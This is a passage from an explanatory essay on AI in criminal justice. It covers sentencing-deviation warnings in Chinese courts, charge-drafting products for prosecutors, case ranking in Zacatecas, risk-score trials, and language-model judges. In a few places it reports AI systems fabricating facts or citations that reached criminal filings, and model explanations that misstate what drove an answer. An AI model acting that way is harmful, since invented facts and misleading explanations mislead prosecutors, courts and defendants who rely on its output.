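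Other provinces have had drafting tools for years. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes one in Jiangsu that generates indictments and sentencing recommendations. It also tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases and produces performance results that can affect promotion. If rewriting the software's drafts slowed a prosecutor down, the same software would record the lower output. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, prosecutors in Anhui launched a province-wide system in April 2025 that recommends which statutes apply. Recommending an article of the criminal code is very close to recommending a charge, since each article usually defines only one or a few offences.

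### Warnings for judges who depart from past cases

Chinese courts have software that suggests sentences. In a drink-driving case, for example, a judge can select factors such as the driver's blood alcohol level and see the average sentence in similar cases. A tool called Xiao Baogong suggests penalties to judges and prosecutors, who are free to ignore them.

Some courts also use the prediction to check the judge's decision. The Diplomat (2019) reported early attempts at an "abnormal judgment warning" for decisions that differed greatly from those in similar cases. The system at Jiangsu's High People's Court reads the case file, predicts a sentence, and issues a warning if the judge's sentence departs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold.

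Suppose a court in the bag case accepts that the baton was work equipment and sentences the man to eight months for forcible seizure. The software has matched the case with armed robberies and predicts 36 months. The difference is 28 months, or 78% of the prediction, which would probably set off a warning. The warning would appear to be about the length of the sentence, even though the gap came from treating the case as a different charge.

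A warning may also result from a bad prediction. The retrieval system that correctly predicted three years for Deng, the timber fraudster, predicted the right range of prison terms in fewer than half of its CAIL2018 cases. If a court's software is no better, many of its warnings will be about sentences with nothing wrong with them.

Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, used fieldwork and official documents to study how these systems affect judges. Judges who want to depart from the cases the software identifies as similar must first justify the departure to the leaders of their court. Internal court authorities, not the law, often define what counts as similar. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo also reports that judges at a court in Jiangsu used the phrase "multiple-choice justice"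 to describe a platform that drafts whole judgments.

Courts have a serious reason to want consistency, since two people who did the same thing should not get very different sentences because they had different judges. A warning could also catch a typing error or a corrupt favour. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of AI assistance for judges, goes further and proposes detecting sentencing deviations automatically, so that courts can correct judges who depart a long way from collective experience. But collective experience can be wrong, and the first judge to notice will look like an outlier.

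National policy is compatible with both views. A 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court reserves rulings for judges. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* reports that the opinion also allows courts to use AI results as a reference when they supervise judges. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

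Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* describes a language-model system in Shenzhen that covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. Courts in dozens more cities will adopt it. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three cases per working day, which leaves a judge little time to justify an unusual sentence in writing.

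### Products that draft charges for American prosecutors

Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, advertises its AI product CoCounsel Legal to prosecutors' offices. It can summarise police reports and witness statements so that prosecutors can "assess case strength and approve charges", and it can write first drafts of charging documents and plea agreements. The company also markets it for finding exculpatory evidence. Pulvino and colleagues quote other marketing that promises "a first draft of potential charges", and note that some offices already report using AI to draft charging documents.

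These phrases cover two different jobs. Some software helps a prosecutor word a charge after choosing the offence, as in Montgomery County. Software that drafts *potential* charges proposes the offences before the prosecutor has chosen, so it is a judgement-making system. Pulvino and colleagues found that an older model's memos tilted towards prosecution, which would matter more when software proposes the offences.

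A charge also changes as a case develops. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, which draws on a former trial attorney's experience, describes a case of alleged assault on a police officer in which the prosecutor added and dropped charges as new evidence arrived. The case moved from the police complaint to a judge and then to a grand jury. The article argues that an office that substitutes AI output for this work loses the ability to justify its decisions. One danger is that software will draft a charge from the first police report, and everyone who handles the case later will edit that draft without asking whether the charge should be brought at all.

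Prosecutors can miss errors in AI-generated drafts. The errors in Nevada County, California, affected four criminal cases, according to CalMatters. CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* reports an allegation that the AI fabricated facts that ended up in the cases. The available reports do not link these errors to charging decisions, but a prosecutor who misses an invented fact in a court filing could also miss one in an indictment.

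### Ranking cases in Zacatecas

Software can influence who faces charges without naming an offence. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, where several of the authors work. The office's database held more than 234,000 investigations in August 2024, and about 55,000 from earlier years were still open. The office receives an average of 1,831 new cases each month, formally closes 746 and settles 217 by other means.

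The model estimates how likely each open case in the intake unit is to leave the unit within six months, because either prosecutors close it or another unit takes it over. Every week it lists the 300 cases with the highest probability. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases using a series of simple questions, such as how many days have passed since the last recorded event. To imitate real use, the researchers trained the model only on data from before each test date.

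On average, 73.5% of the listed cases left the unit within six months (about 220 on a list of 300), compared with 25.8% of cases chosen at random (about 77). The strongest signals were recent activity and transfers between units, so the model mostly detects cases that are already moving. It has no access to the evidence because the database does not include case-file documents.

The same predictions produce a second list, of the 1,000 cases least likely to be resolved soon. The system flags those that may have passed the time limit for prosecution. For an offence that carries a prison sentence of between a and b years, the limit in Zacatecas is:

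T = (a + b) / 2, with a minimum of three years

The database does not record the exact offence. "Theft", for instance, covers several versions with different penalties, so the main analysis uses the average of their time limits. If one version had a limit of three years and another had seven, the system would use five. It would then flag a theft case that had been open for six years, even if the seven-year limit applied and the prosecutor still had a year left. The database also does not record when the time limit legally began or any events that interrupted it. The model flagged about 319 of the 1,000 cases on average, and the researchers treat these flags as prompts for human review.

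The researchers plan a randomised trial with the 600 highest-ranked cases each week. For six weeks, half will get priority and half will go through the normal process. They will then compare how many cases in each group finish within six months. This is a good test of whether the list speeds up work, but not of whether prosecutors closed the right cases, because hasty and justified closures both count as finished.

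### Reports of robot judges

News stories about robot judges often describe more modest systems. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" to decide small claims of less than €7,000, which are civil disputes rather than criminal cases. In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice said that it had no such project and was looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

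According to Guo and Yang, the "AI Virtual Judge" at the Beijing Internet Court is a synthetic voice and image that handles repetitive tasks at the court's reception stage. The Pudong program was for prosecutors and had no power to convict anyone, but Science and Technology Daily introduced it by claiming that a robot judge had "become a reality".

Chen reports in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that by 2022 a national system was connected to the desk of every working judge and could alter what it identified as human errors in a verdict. This claim is harder to assess because its source, the director of the Supreme People's Court's own information centre, had an interest in showing that the system was important. A connection to every desk also does not show how many verdicts the software changed.

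### Which misuses have happened

The table separates misuses with evidence of actual practice from those that remain fears.

| Possible misuse | Status |
|---|---|
| Putting pressure on judges who depart from similar cases | Documented in China |
| Charging people faster under vague offences | Vague charges are documented; a role for software is feared |
| Stacking charges to force guilty pleas | Feared; researchers have reported the use of sentence predictions in plea talks |
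| Wording a report to obtain a particular charge | Feared; experiments show that some models are vulnerable |
| Letting a tool for sorting cases decide them | Feared; the Zacatecas researchers warn of a related risk |

Luo's research is the main evidence for the first of these. It documents that judges must justify a departure, but not how often they change a sentence to avoid doing so.

Picking quarrels is the clearest example of a vague offence. It covers random beatings and harassment, but also creating a disturbance in a public place, and the South China Morning Post describes it as a catch-all charge often used to stifle dissent. A model trained on past convictions would learn to predict the charge for the kinds of protest the courts had punished. A prosecutor can check a predicted theft charge against a receipt or a valuation, but whether a protest was a serious disturbance is much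 more a matter of opinion.

Slow paperwork also limits how many people an office can charge. If each case takes half a day to write up, one prosecutor can charge ten protesters in a 40-hour week. If software cuts that time to half an hour, the prosecutor can charge 80. No public account shows prosecutors using either Shanghai system in this way. Software that required a source for every element of the offence could make weak charges harder to bring.

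Charge stacking means adding charges so that a defendant has more to lose at trial. Suppose someone faces one charge with a two-year sentence and a 50% chance of conviction. The expected sentence is one year, so an offer of 18 months in return for a guilty plea looks poor. The prosecutor then adds a second charge, which carries four more years but has only a 25% chance of conviction. The expected total rises to two years (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4), and the same offer now looks attractive, although the evidence for the first charge has not changed. A program that lists every arguable offence would make this tactic easier, but it could also help an honest prosecutor find a charge that fits the case better.

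Sentence predictions can create similar pressure. Wu and Lin report that prosecutors in Shanghai may show a defendant the system's forecast, such as three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. An accurate forecast would be useful to some defendants, but their lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know the prosecutor is using it, so they cannot check whether it has matched their client with the wrong cases.

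Anyone who can see the prediction while writing the report could manipulate the wording to change it. An and colleagues' experiment showed that a model may change its answer for a knife but not for a baton. An officer in the bag case who wanted a robbery charge might therefore replace "baton" with "weapon" and see whether the answer changed. No officer is known to have done this.

A slanted phrase could also appear unintentionally. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) explains that drafting tools turn recorded audio into a transcript and then into a narrative, using algorithms to pick out key details about people and their actions. The vendors keep those algorithms secret even from the police. If such a tool described the man as "armed", the officer who approved the report might be unable to explain where the word came from.

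A sorting tool can end up deciding cases, without any change to its code, if people treat its output as final. Sobrino and colleagues warn that people could mistake their time-limit flags for definitive legal conclusions. A supervisor under pressure to reduce the backlog might close all 319 flagged cases at once, including some that prosecutors could still pursue. The ranking could also be self-fulfilling, because if prosecutors stop looking at the cases at the bottom of the list, those cases will stay unresolved until the time limit runs out.

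## Does a human who signs the decision still make it?

A person who signs a decision might have decided differently without software that proposed the charge or sentence, so the signature proves little about who made the decision. Defenders of such software usually say that a human decides in the end, as China's Supreme People's Court does when it reserves rulings for judges. American researchers have measured how much advice from software changes decisions, mostly by studying scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date.

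Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In the bag case, a prosecutor with this bias would sign the robbery indictment without asking what the baton was for. Anchoring, which means being pulled towards the first answer seen, can affect even someone who checks carefully. A judge who starts from a predicted sentence of 36 months may read the whole file, find the prediction too high and settle on 24 months, but would have chosen eight months without seeing the prediction. Selective deference means following advice only when it supports what one already wants to do. A prosecutor who already wanted a robbery charge would cite the software if it proposed robbery and ignore it if it proposed forcible seizure.

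Anchoring can occur without a computer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, reports that professional judges show it in experiments with invented cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites evidence from real courts, where officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence, and those mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed.

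### How risk scores work

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, combines a defendant's age with their criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no warning about violence. A local formula then turns these results into a recommendation on bail. Less is public about the method behind COMPAS, a commercial product, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

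Neither tool is very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including these two, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called AUC. Roughly, this means that if one person went on to offend and another did not, the tool would give the first a higher score 64 to 73 times in 100, compared with 50 times for guessing.

COMPAS also started a long argument about racial bias, partly because a score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are 60% for both groups. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

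### Two trials of the same score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial there. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave it to the officer only when the case number was even. The officer also had a sworn police account of the incident and could hear from lawyers on both sides. In the first 1,891 cases, seeing the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

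Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares each decision in the trial with the PSA's recommendation, including in cases where the officer never saw the recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The Utah judges worked from paper files without a hearing, which is closer to how a prosecutor chooses a charge. The table gives percentages of all cases, calculated from the two sets of results.

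| | Dane County, advice hidden | Dane County, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 74.8 | 74.4 | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9 | 75.5 | 42.3 | 48.3 |

Judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. In Dane County, the total number of people given cash bail hardly changed, so the advice must have moved some people from cash bail to release and others from release to cash bail. Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA, and they still required cash in most of the cases where they saw a recommendation to release.

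A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of automation bias. In Dane County, decisions matched the advice 70% of the time when nobody in the courtroom had seen it. If a prosecutors' office reported that its staff accept 90% of the charges its software proposes, they might be approving charges without scrutiny, or most of the cases might be easy. The office could find out by hiding the proposal in a random half of its cases and comparing how often staff choose the proposed charge in each half.

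It is harder to tell whether the advice improved decisions, because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done after an unconditional release. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Since the two groups in Dane County were alike, each contained about the same share of people who would offend if released. If more of those people were free in one group, that group must also have had fewer correct decisions to require cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare error rates and found no improvement from showing the PSA. Following the PSA automatically would have led to worse decisions, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would not have offended. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the human.

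*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the Dane County trial, found moderate changes in decisions but none in their consequences. Among people with a score of 5 for new offences, 45% were released on a promise when the officer could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. The overall rate of new offences was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones. Another is that bail made little difference, since only about 5% of people would misbehave after release on a promise but not after a small cash bail.

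### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Those who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups were nearly the same apart from the recommendation, but those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

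Judges still rejected much of the advice, and fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing the change in sentences after its introduction with the change for offenders it did not cover. The total use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Judges sent fewer low-scoring people to prison and more high-scoring ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

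The judges also seemed to use the score less over the years. Similarly, in a large Texas county, the effects of a new risk assessment for bail disappeared within two months. A short trial of charging software could therefore exaggerate its lasting influence, though people may be less likely to ignore a draft indictment than a score, because the draft saves them an hour's work.

### Blame in Kentucky

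A change in Kentucky's bail law makes it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. Bail judges there could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law kept the same risk calculation but recommended that judges require no money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

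Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate risk scores, but before the law, judges released people without money bail in only 32% of cases. Afterwards, releases without money bail rose by about half for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently ignored in about a fifth of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

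Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. In a simple model, the judge compares two expected costs:

cost of requiring money = chance of detention × blame for a detention

cost of leniency = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose that requiring money leads to detention half the time, and the judge counts the blame for a detention as 1. The expected blame from requiring money is then 0.5. If 20% of released defendants would misbehave and the judge counts the blame for misbehavior as 4, the expected blame from leniency is 0.8, so the judge requires money. Now suppose the new recommendation cuts the blame for misbehavior to 2, because the judge can point to the legislature. The predicted risk is still 20%, but the expected blame from leniency falls to 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant.

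The data fit this account but do not record the judges' reasoning. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. A vendor's software would not have the same authority, although a head prosecutor's instruction to use it might.

Officials can be blamed for departing from a tool's advice. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Advice can also settle a case when the arguments are evenly balanced. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending cases, one involving a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted release on a promise. The official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which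 favoured release.

### When people override the advice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In one laboratory experiment they cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Their conclusion is a fair reading of the Dane County and Virginia results, but they leave out Albright's Kentucky study, which found a much larger effect. The tools they review give a score and at most a short recommendation, so the review provides little evidence about software that writes out an argument.

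Some overrides correct a weakness in the advice. Young people reoffend more often, so Virginia's tool gave them high scores, but courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool raised the chance of jail or prison for young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In their simulations, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

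However, the same judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Letting reviewers disagree with the tool can therefore protect some defendants and harm others, so an office would need to examine its overrides as well as its software.

Judges differ widely in how often they follow a tool's advice. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that 15% of judges followed advice to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The frequent followers released more than three times as many defendants as the infrequent ones, with no difference in reoffending. The researchers could not explain half of the variation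 from what they knew about the judges. A defendant's chance of release depended a good deal on which judge reviewed the advice.

Few of these disagreements seem to improve on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct. The best reason to keep a human reviewer is that the reviewer knows something relevant that the software does not, such as the guard's shift roster.

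### From a score to a proposed charge

The role of blame is the part of this research that applies best to charging. A prosecutor's mistake is public if they drop a case and the suspect then hurts someone, but overcharging may never be discovered if the suspect pleads guilty. Software that recommended a robbery charge would add to this imbalance, because a prosecutor who chose forcible seizure instead would have to explain why. A recommendation not to charge could likewise protect cautious prosecutors from blame, as recommendations did for Kentucky's judges.

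A proposed charge would probably influence a prosecutor more than a risk score influences a judge. A judge can weigh a score against the facts of the arrest, but a charge prediction program has already interpreted those facts, and may add reasons and a draft indictment that change how the prosecutor reads the evidence. Rejecting the program's output also takes more work. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone, but a prosecutor who rejects a draft has to write a new one.

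None of the findings on the accuracy of bail decisions apply to charge prediction. A bail decision can be checked against later events, at least for people who are released, but no later event, including a guilty plea, shows whether the baton was a weapon.

Software that influences a prosecutor can also affect other decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another study they review, judges tended to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk when the current charge was serious. If software led a prosecutor to charge a bag-snatching as robbery, an American defendant might wait for trial in jail as a result, even if the bail judge never used the software.

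### Judges with a language model

The largest trial of a language model in courts measured how much work judges completed. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

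Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with only the general course. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. The judges did not report working longer hours. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality were stable or slightly better.

Judges mostly used JudgeGPT for legal research and help with writing. The training steered them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to catch. The trial is good evidence that a language model can speed up a court when judges use it as a support tool, but it did not test whether judges change their verdicts when a model proposes one. The fall in appeals is mildly reassuring, though people may accept a wrong judgment because an appeal costs too much.

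There seems to be no comparable trial in which prosecutors chose charges with and without a model's advice. Pulvino and colleagues warn that memos that favour prosecution could anchor prosecutors towards harsher outcomes, but their experiment tested the memos themselves, not their effect on prosecutors.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different answer from the software's. Kentucky's judges decided bail in a few minutes by phone. Research on automation bias suggests that workload affects how people respond to advice. An office that buys charging software so that each prosecutor can handle twice as many cases may leave too little time for the human review it relies on as a safeguard.

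The reviewer also has to see what the advice is based on. Kentucky's judges heard the risk level but not the score behind it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring table, in which a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, enough on its own to move someone from low to moderate risk. A judge who heard only "moderate" could not tell whether this one fact explained the label. A prosecutor who sees only "Robbery, 71%" has the same problem.

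People should not be penalised for disagreeing with the system, as Chinese judges can be when they have to defend a departure to their court's leaders. It is sensible to ask for reasons, since some overrides are careless or biased. But if only those who disagree have to write an explanation, agreeing becomes the easier way to get through the day's cases. An office could ask for the same short explanation whether someone agrees or disagrees, and leave the number of overrides out of promotion decisions.

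In laboratory experiments where people judged invented defendants with the help of a supposed AI system, wrong advice misled participants most when they saw it before giving their own judgement. The prosecutor in the bag case could therefore read the interview and write down a provisional charge, with a sentence on what the baton was for, before opening the software's proposal. If the final charge was different, the defence could ask why the prosecutor had changed their mind.

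## Should software ever decide, and who would answer for its errors?

Software saves prosecutors little time if they must write down a charge before opening its proposal. If reviewing proposals carefully removes most of the software's benefit, and doing it carelessly protects no one, a government might prefer to let software decide some cases alone.

### The case for letting software decide

Delay is the most practical reason to let software decide. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), police in England arrested a boy in April 2024 over an offence he had allegedly committed at the age of 11. Prosecutors took until October 2025 to decide to charge him, and he was still awaiting trial in November 2026, aged 14. Investigation probably took up some of the 18 months before the charging decision, and a program would not shorten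 that part. But it could name a charge within a minute of receiving the file, and a child changes a great deal while a file sits unread.

Human decisions also vary for reasons unrelated to the case. In the American bail research, a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on the judge. Using a single program for every file would remove that kind of luck. Researchers could also test the program in a way that is impossible with a working prosecutor, by running the bag case through it a thousand times, changing only the man's name or home town, and counting how often the charge changes. If the test exposed a bias, engineers could try to correct it for the whole country at once.

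Supporters can also appeal to democracy. Legislatures write the criminal law, so an official who bends it for a likeable defendant uses a power the legislature may never have granted. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, write that judges often face a tension between following the rules and responding to the circumstances of the case. If a program always followed the rules, mercy would be left to legislators, who could write it into the code where everyone could read it.

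This argument is strong for offences that depend on one measurement, such as driving above a speed limit. It is weaker when the measurement is easy but the dispute is about what a word means, as with the guard's baton.

Consistency is also less certain than supporters assume. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of textual interpretation to 16 commercial language models, in a project of more than 800,000 queries. She found the answers inconsistent over time, so the same product might answer the same question differently a few months later. An office could prevent this by freezing one version of a model, but that version would go out of date as the law changed, and replacing it could suddenly change the treatment of every suspect.

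### GPT-4o and a war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison between a language model and real judges tested how closely each followed legal rules. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an exercise that 31 US federal judges had already done, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), traces the appeal to a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

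The appeal came in four versions, with the defendant either more or less sympathetic and the lower court's decision either following or conflicting with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal point). A judge who cared only about the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant was portrayed. GPT-4o did this, much as law students had in the same exercise. The federal judges treated the sympathetic defendant more favourably, although the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* describes this influence as being at the margins.

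The human sample in this comparison was small. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, about eight to each, so one judge changing sides would move that version's result by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o can be run any number of times, but even a thousand runs on the same appeal would show only how one model handles one legal problem. The original experiment was also several years old, so GPT-4o's training data may have included a description of it.

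Posner and Saran's second comparison, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a civil dispute over a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so in about half of their decisions. This result makes it hard to argue that current models are bad at applying a stated rule.

It does not necessarily make them better judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces a column suggesting that the judges' response to sympathy in the first experiment could be either a human failing or a kind of wisdom. It looks more like a failing in a war-crimes appeal about a point of law, because the defendant's likeability is legally irrelevant.

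A charging decision is different, because a prosecutor may properly consider a confession or the victim's forgiveness. A strict reader of "with weapons" would charge the man in the bag case with robbery. A prosecutor could hesitate over that result without breaking any rule, and might then call the man's employer. The models that Lu and colleagues tested had particular trouble with such discretionary cases, so a model's success on the appeal is a poor guide to how it would use a power to show mercy.

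### Bias in models that act as judges

A model whose output is unaffected by sympathetic details in one exercise may still respond to other details that should not matter in another. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested for this in Chinese criminal cases. The researchers defined 65 labels for features of a case, such as the defendant's sex, and varied them while keeping the other facts the same. This produced 177,100 case descriptions, which they gave to 16 language models.

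They measured inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model sentences the defendants in 100 cases twice, once with each described as a local resident and once as a migrant. If the sentence changes in 30 cases, and is harsher for the migrant in 15 and more lenient in 15, the model is inconsistent, but neither group does worse on average. If it is harsher for the migrant in 25 of the 30 and more lenient in five, the model is also biased against migrants. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for the other, even if the errors go in both directions.

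All three faults were common across the models, and bias was strongest for demographic labels. Larger and newer models were not reliably fairer, and models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. A plausible reason is that the real sentences contain bias, which a model reproduces when it predicts them accurately.

A 2026 study tested whether language models acting as sentencing judges show two tendencies that psychologists had already found in people. The virtuous victim effect means thinking better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. The halo effect means letting one impressive fact about a person, such as a prestigious job, improve one's opinion of everything else about them. The models generally showed a stronger virtuous victim effect than people did and a somewhat weaker halo effect, but the results differed greatly between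 models.

This is consistent with Posner and Saran's result. A model could work out the legal answer to their appeal from precedent, but sentencing leaves room for judgement, and irrelevant details have more influence where the rules don't settle the answer. In the bag case, a program might treat the snatcher the same whether he was a guard or a banker, yet still propose a harsher outcome if the police report described the woman as a devoted nurse.

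Supporters of automation can fairly reply that these experiments prove their point about testing. Researchers found the faults by changing one detail at a time, and a buyer could demand the same test before using a model. But this works only if somebody runs the test and publishes the result, and if the fault can be fixed. Deleting the victim's occupation from every file is easy, but her address or the way she speaks may reveal the same information.

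### Judges make law as well as apply it

The most fundamental objection to machine judges applies even if they are accurate. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) argue that judges shape the law as they apply it, above all in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where a higher court's ruling binds later courts. A program trained on past judgments models what judges have done, but giving it a judge's job would also give it a role in making law. The researchers thought existing models entirely unfit for that task.

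In the English case *R v JTB* (2009), judges had to work out what Parliament meant and take responsibility for the answer, which a forecast based on earlier verdicts could not have done for them. The law once presumed that a child aged 10 to 13 did not understand that an act was seriously wrong, unless prosecutors proved otherwise. Parliament abolished the presumption in 1998, but the wording left room to argue that a child could still raise this lack of understanding as a defence. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that no such defence had survived, and its ruling affected every child of that age prosecuted afterwards.

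Few criminal cases raise a new legal question, so software could decide the routine ones and pass the rest to people, but somebody would have to recognise the unusual cases. A handbag snatching looks routine until a defence lawyer asks whether an object that the accused carries for work can be a weapon. If a program answers that question as courts usually have, no court considers the lawyer's argument. The program's charges would later become training data and make the old answer look better established than it was.

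Part of the 2024 argument is out of date, since current models can propose a new reading of a statute and defend it well. Valvoda and colleagues anticipated this, and hold that ethical problems would remain even if models were as capable as people. Judges who change the law are subject to appeals, published opinions and, in some places, elections, none of which apply to a company that changes a model's weights.

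### Reasons that a defendant can dispute

A defendant can challenge a charge only if someone gives reasons for it. An output such as "Robbery, 71%" gives him no reasons to dispute. If he is told that the charge is robbery because his baton was a weapon and he carried it to commit crimes, he can use a shift roster to show that he carried it for work.

Language models have weakened this objection, since they can write pages of reasons on request. But a model's explanation is also generated text, and it may leave out the detail that determined the result. In An and colleagues' experiment, BERT often changed its answer for a knife but seldom for a baton. An explanation that cited coercion would have misled readers about what the model had learned. A prosecutor may also decide on instinct and find the justification afterwards, but can be cross-examined, at least in principle, about what they knew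 and when.

A simple way to check the reasons a program gives for a charge is to remove the fact they mention and see whether the charge changes. A defence lawyer would need access to the program to do this, and the lawyers in Shanghai whose clients receive sentence forecasts do not have it.

### From elected prosecutors to vendors

Some elected prosecutors in the United States win office by promising to treat certain offences more or less severely. A program that chose charges would also apply a policy, even if nobody had written it down. Suppose an office receives 2,000 shoplifting files a year and charges everyone whom its program scores above 60. The vendor then releases an update that raises scores slightly, and 150 more people score above 60. The office's charging policy has become harsher, though the prosecutor has not announced a change and may not know about it.

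Software can also make policy more visible. At present a prosecutor's office's real policy depends on its deputies' habits, and even the head of the office may not know that one deputy diverts first-time shoplifters while another charges them all. Voters could debate a written threshold at an election. This argument holds if the office sets the threshold, can see the effect of an update before accepting it, and tells the public about both. It fails if the vendor treats these details as trade secrets, as the makers of police report-writing tools do with their algorithms.

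The objection is weaker in countries such as China and England, where voters do not choose prosecutors. Even there, a public official sets charging policy and can be asked to defend it.

### Should researchers publish such systems?

Some researchers have questioned whether work on automated judgement should be published at all. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), Leins, Lau and Baldwin use as their example a 2019 paper from a major language-technology conference, on a program that predicts prison terms from the facts and charges in Chinese cases. They ask whether the conference should have accepted the paper, who should make that decision, and on what basis.

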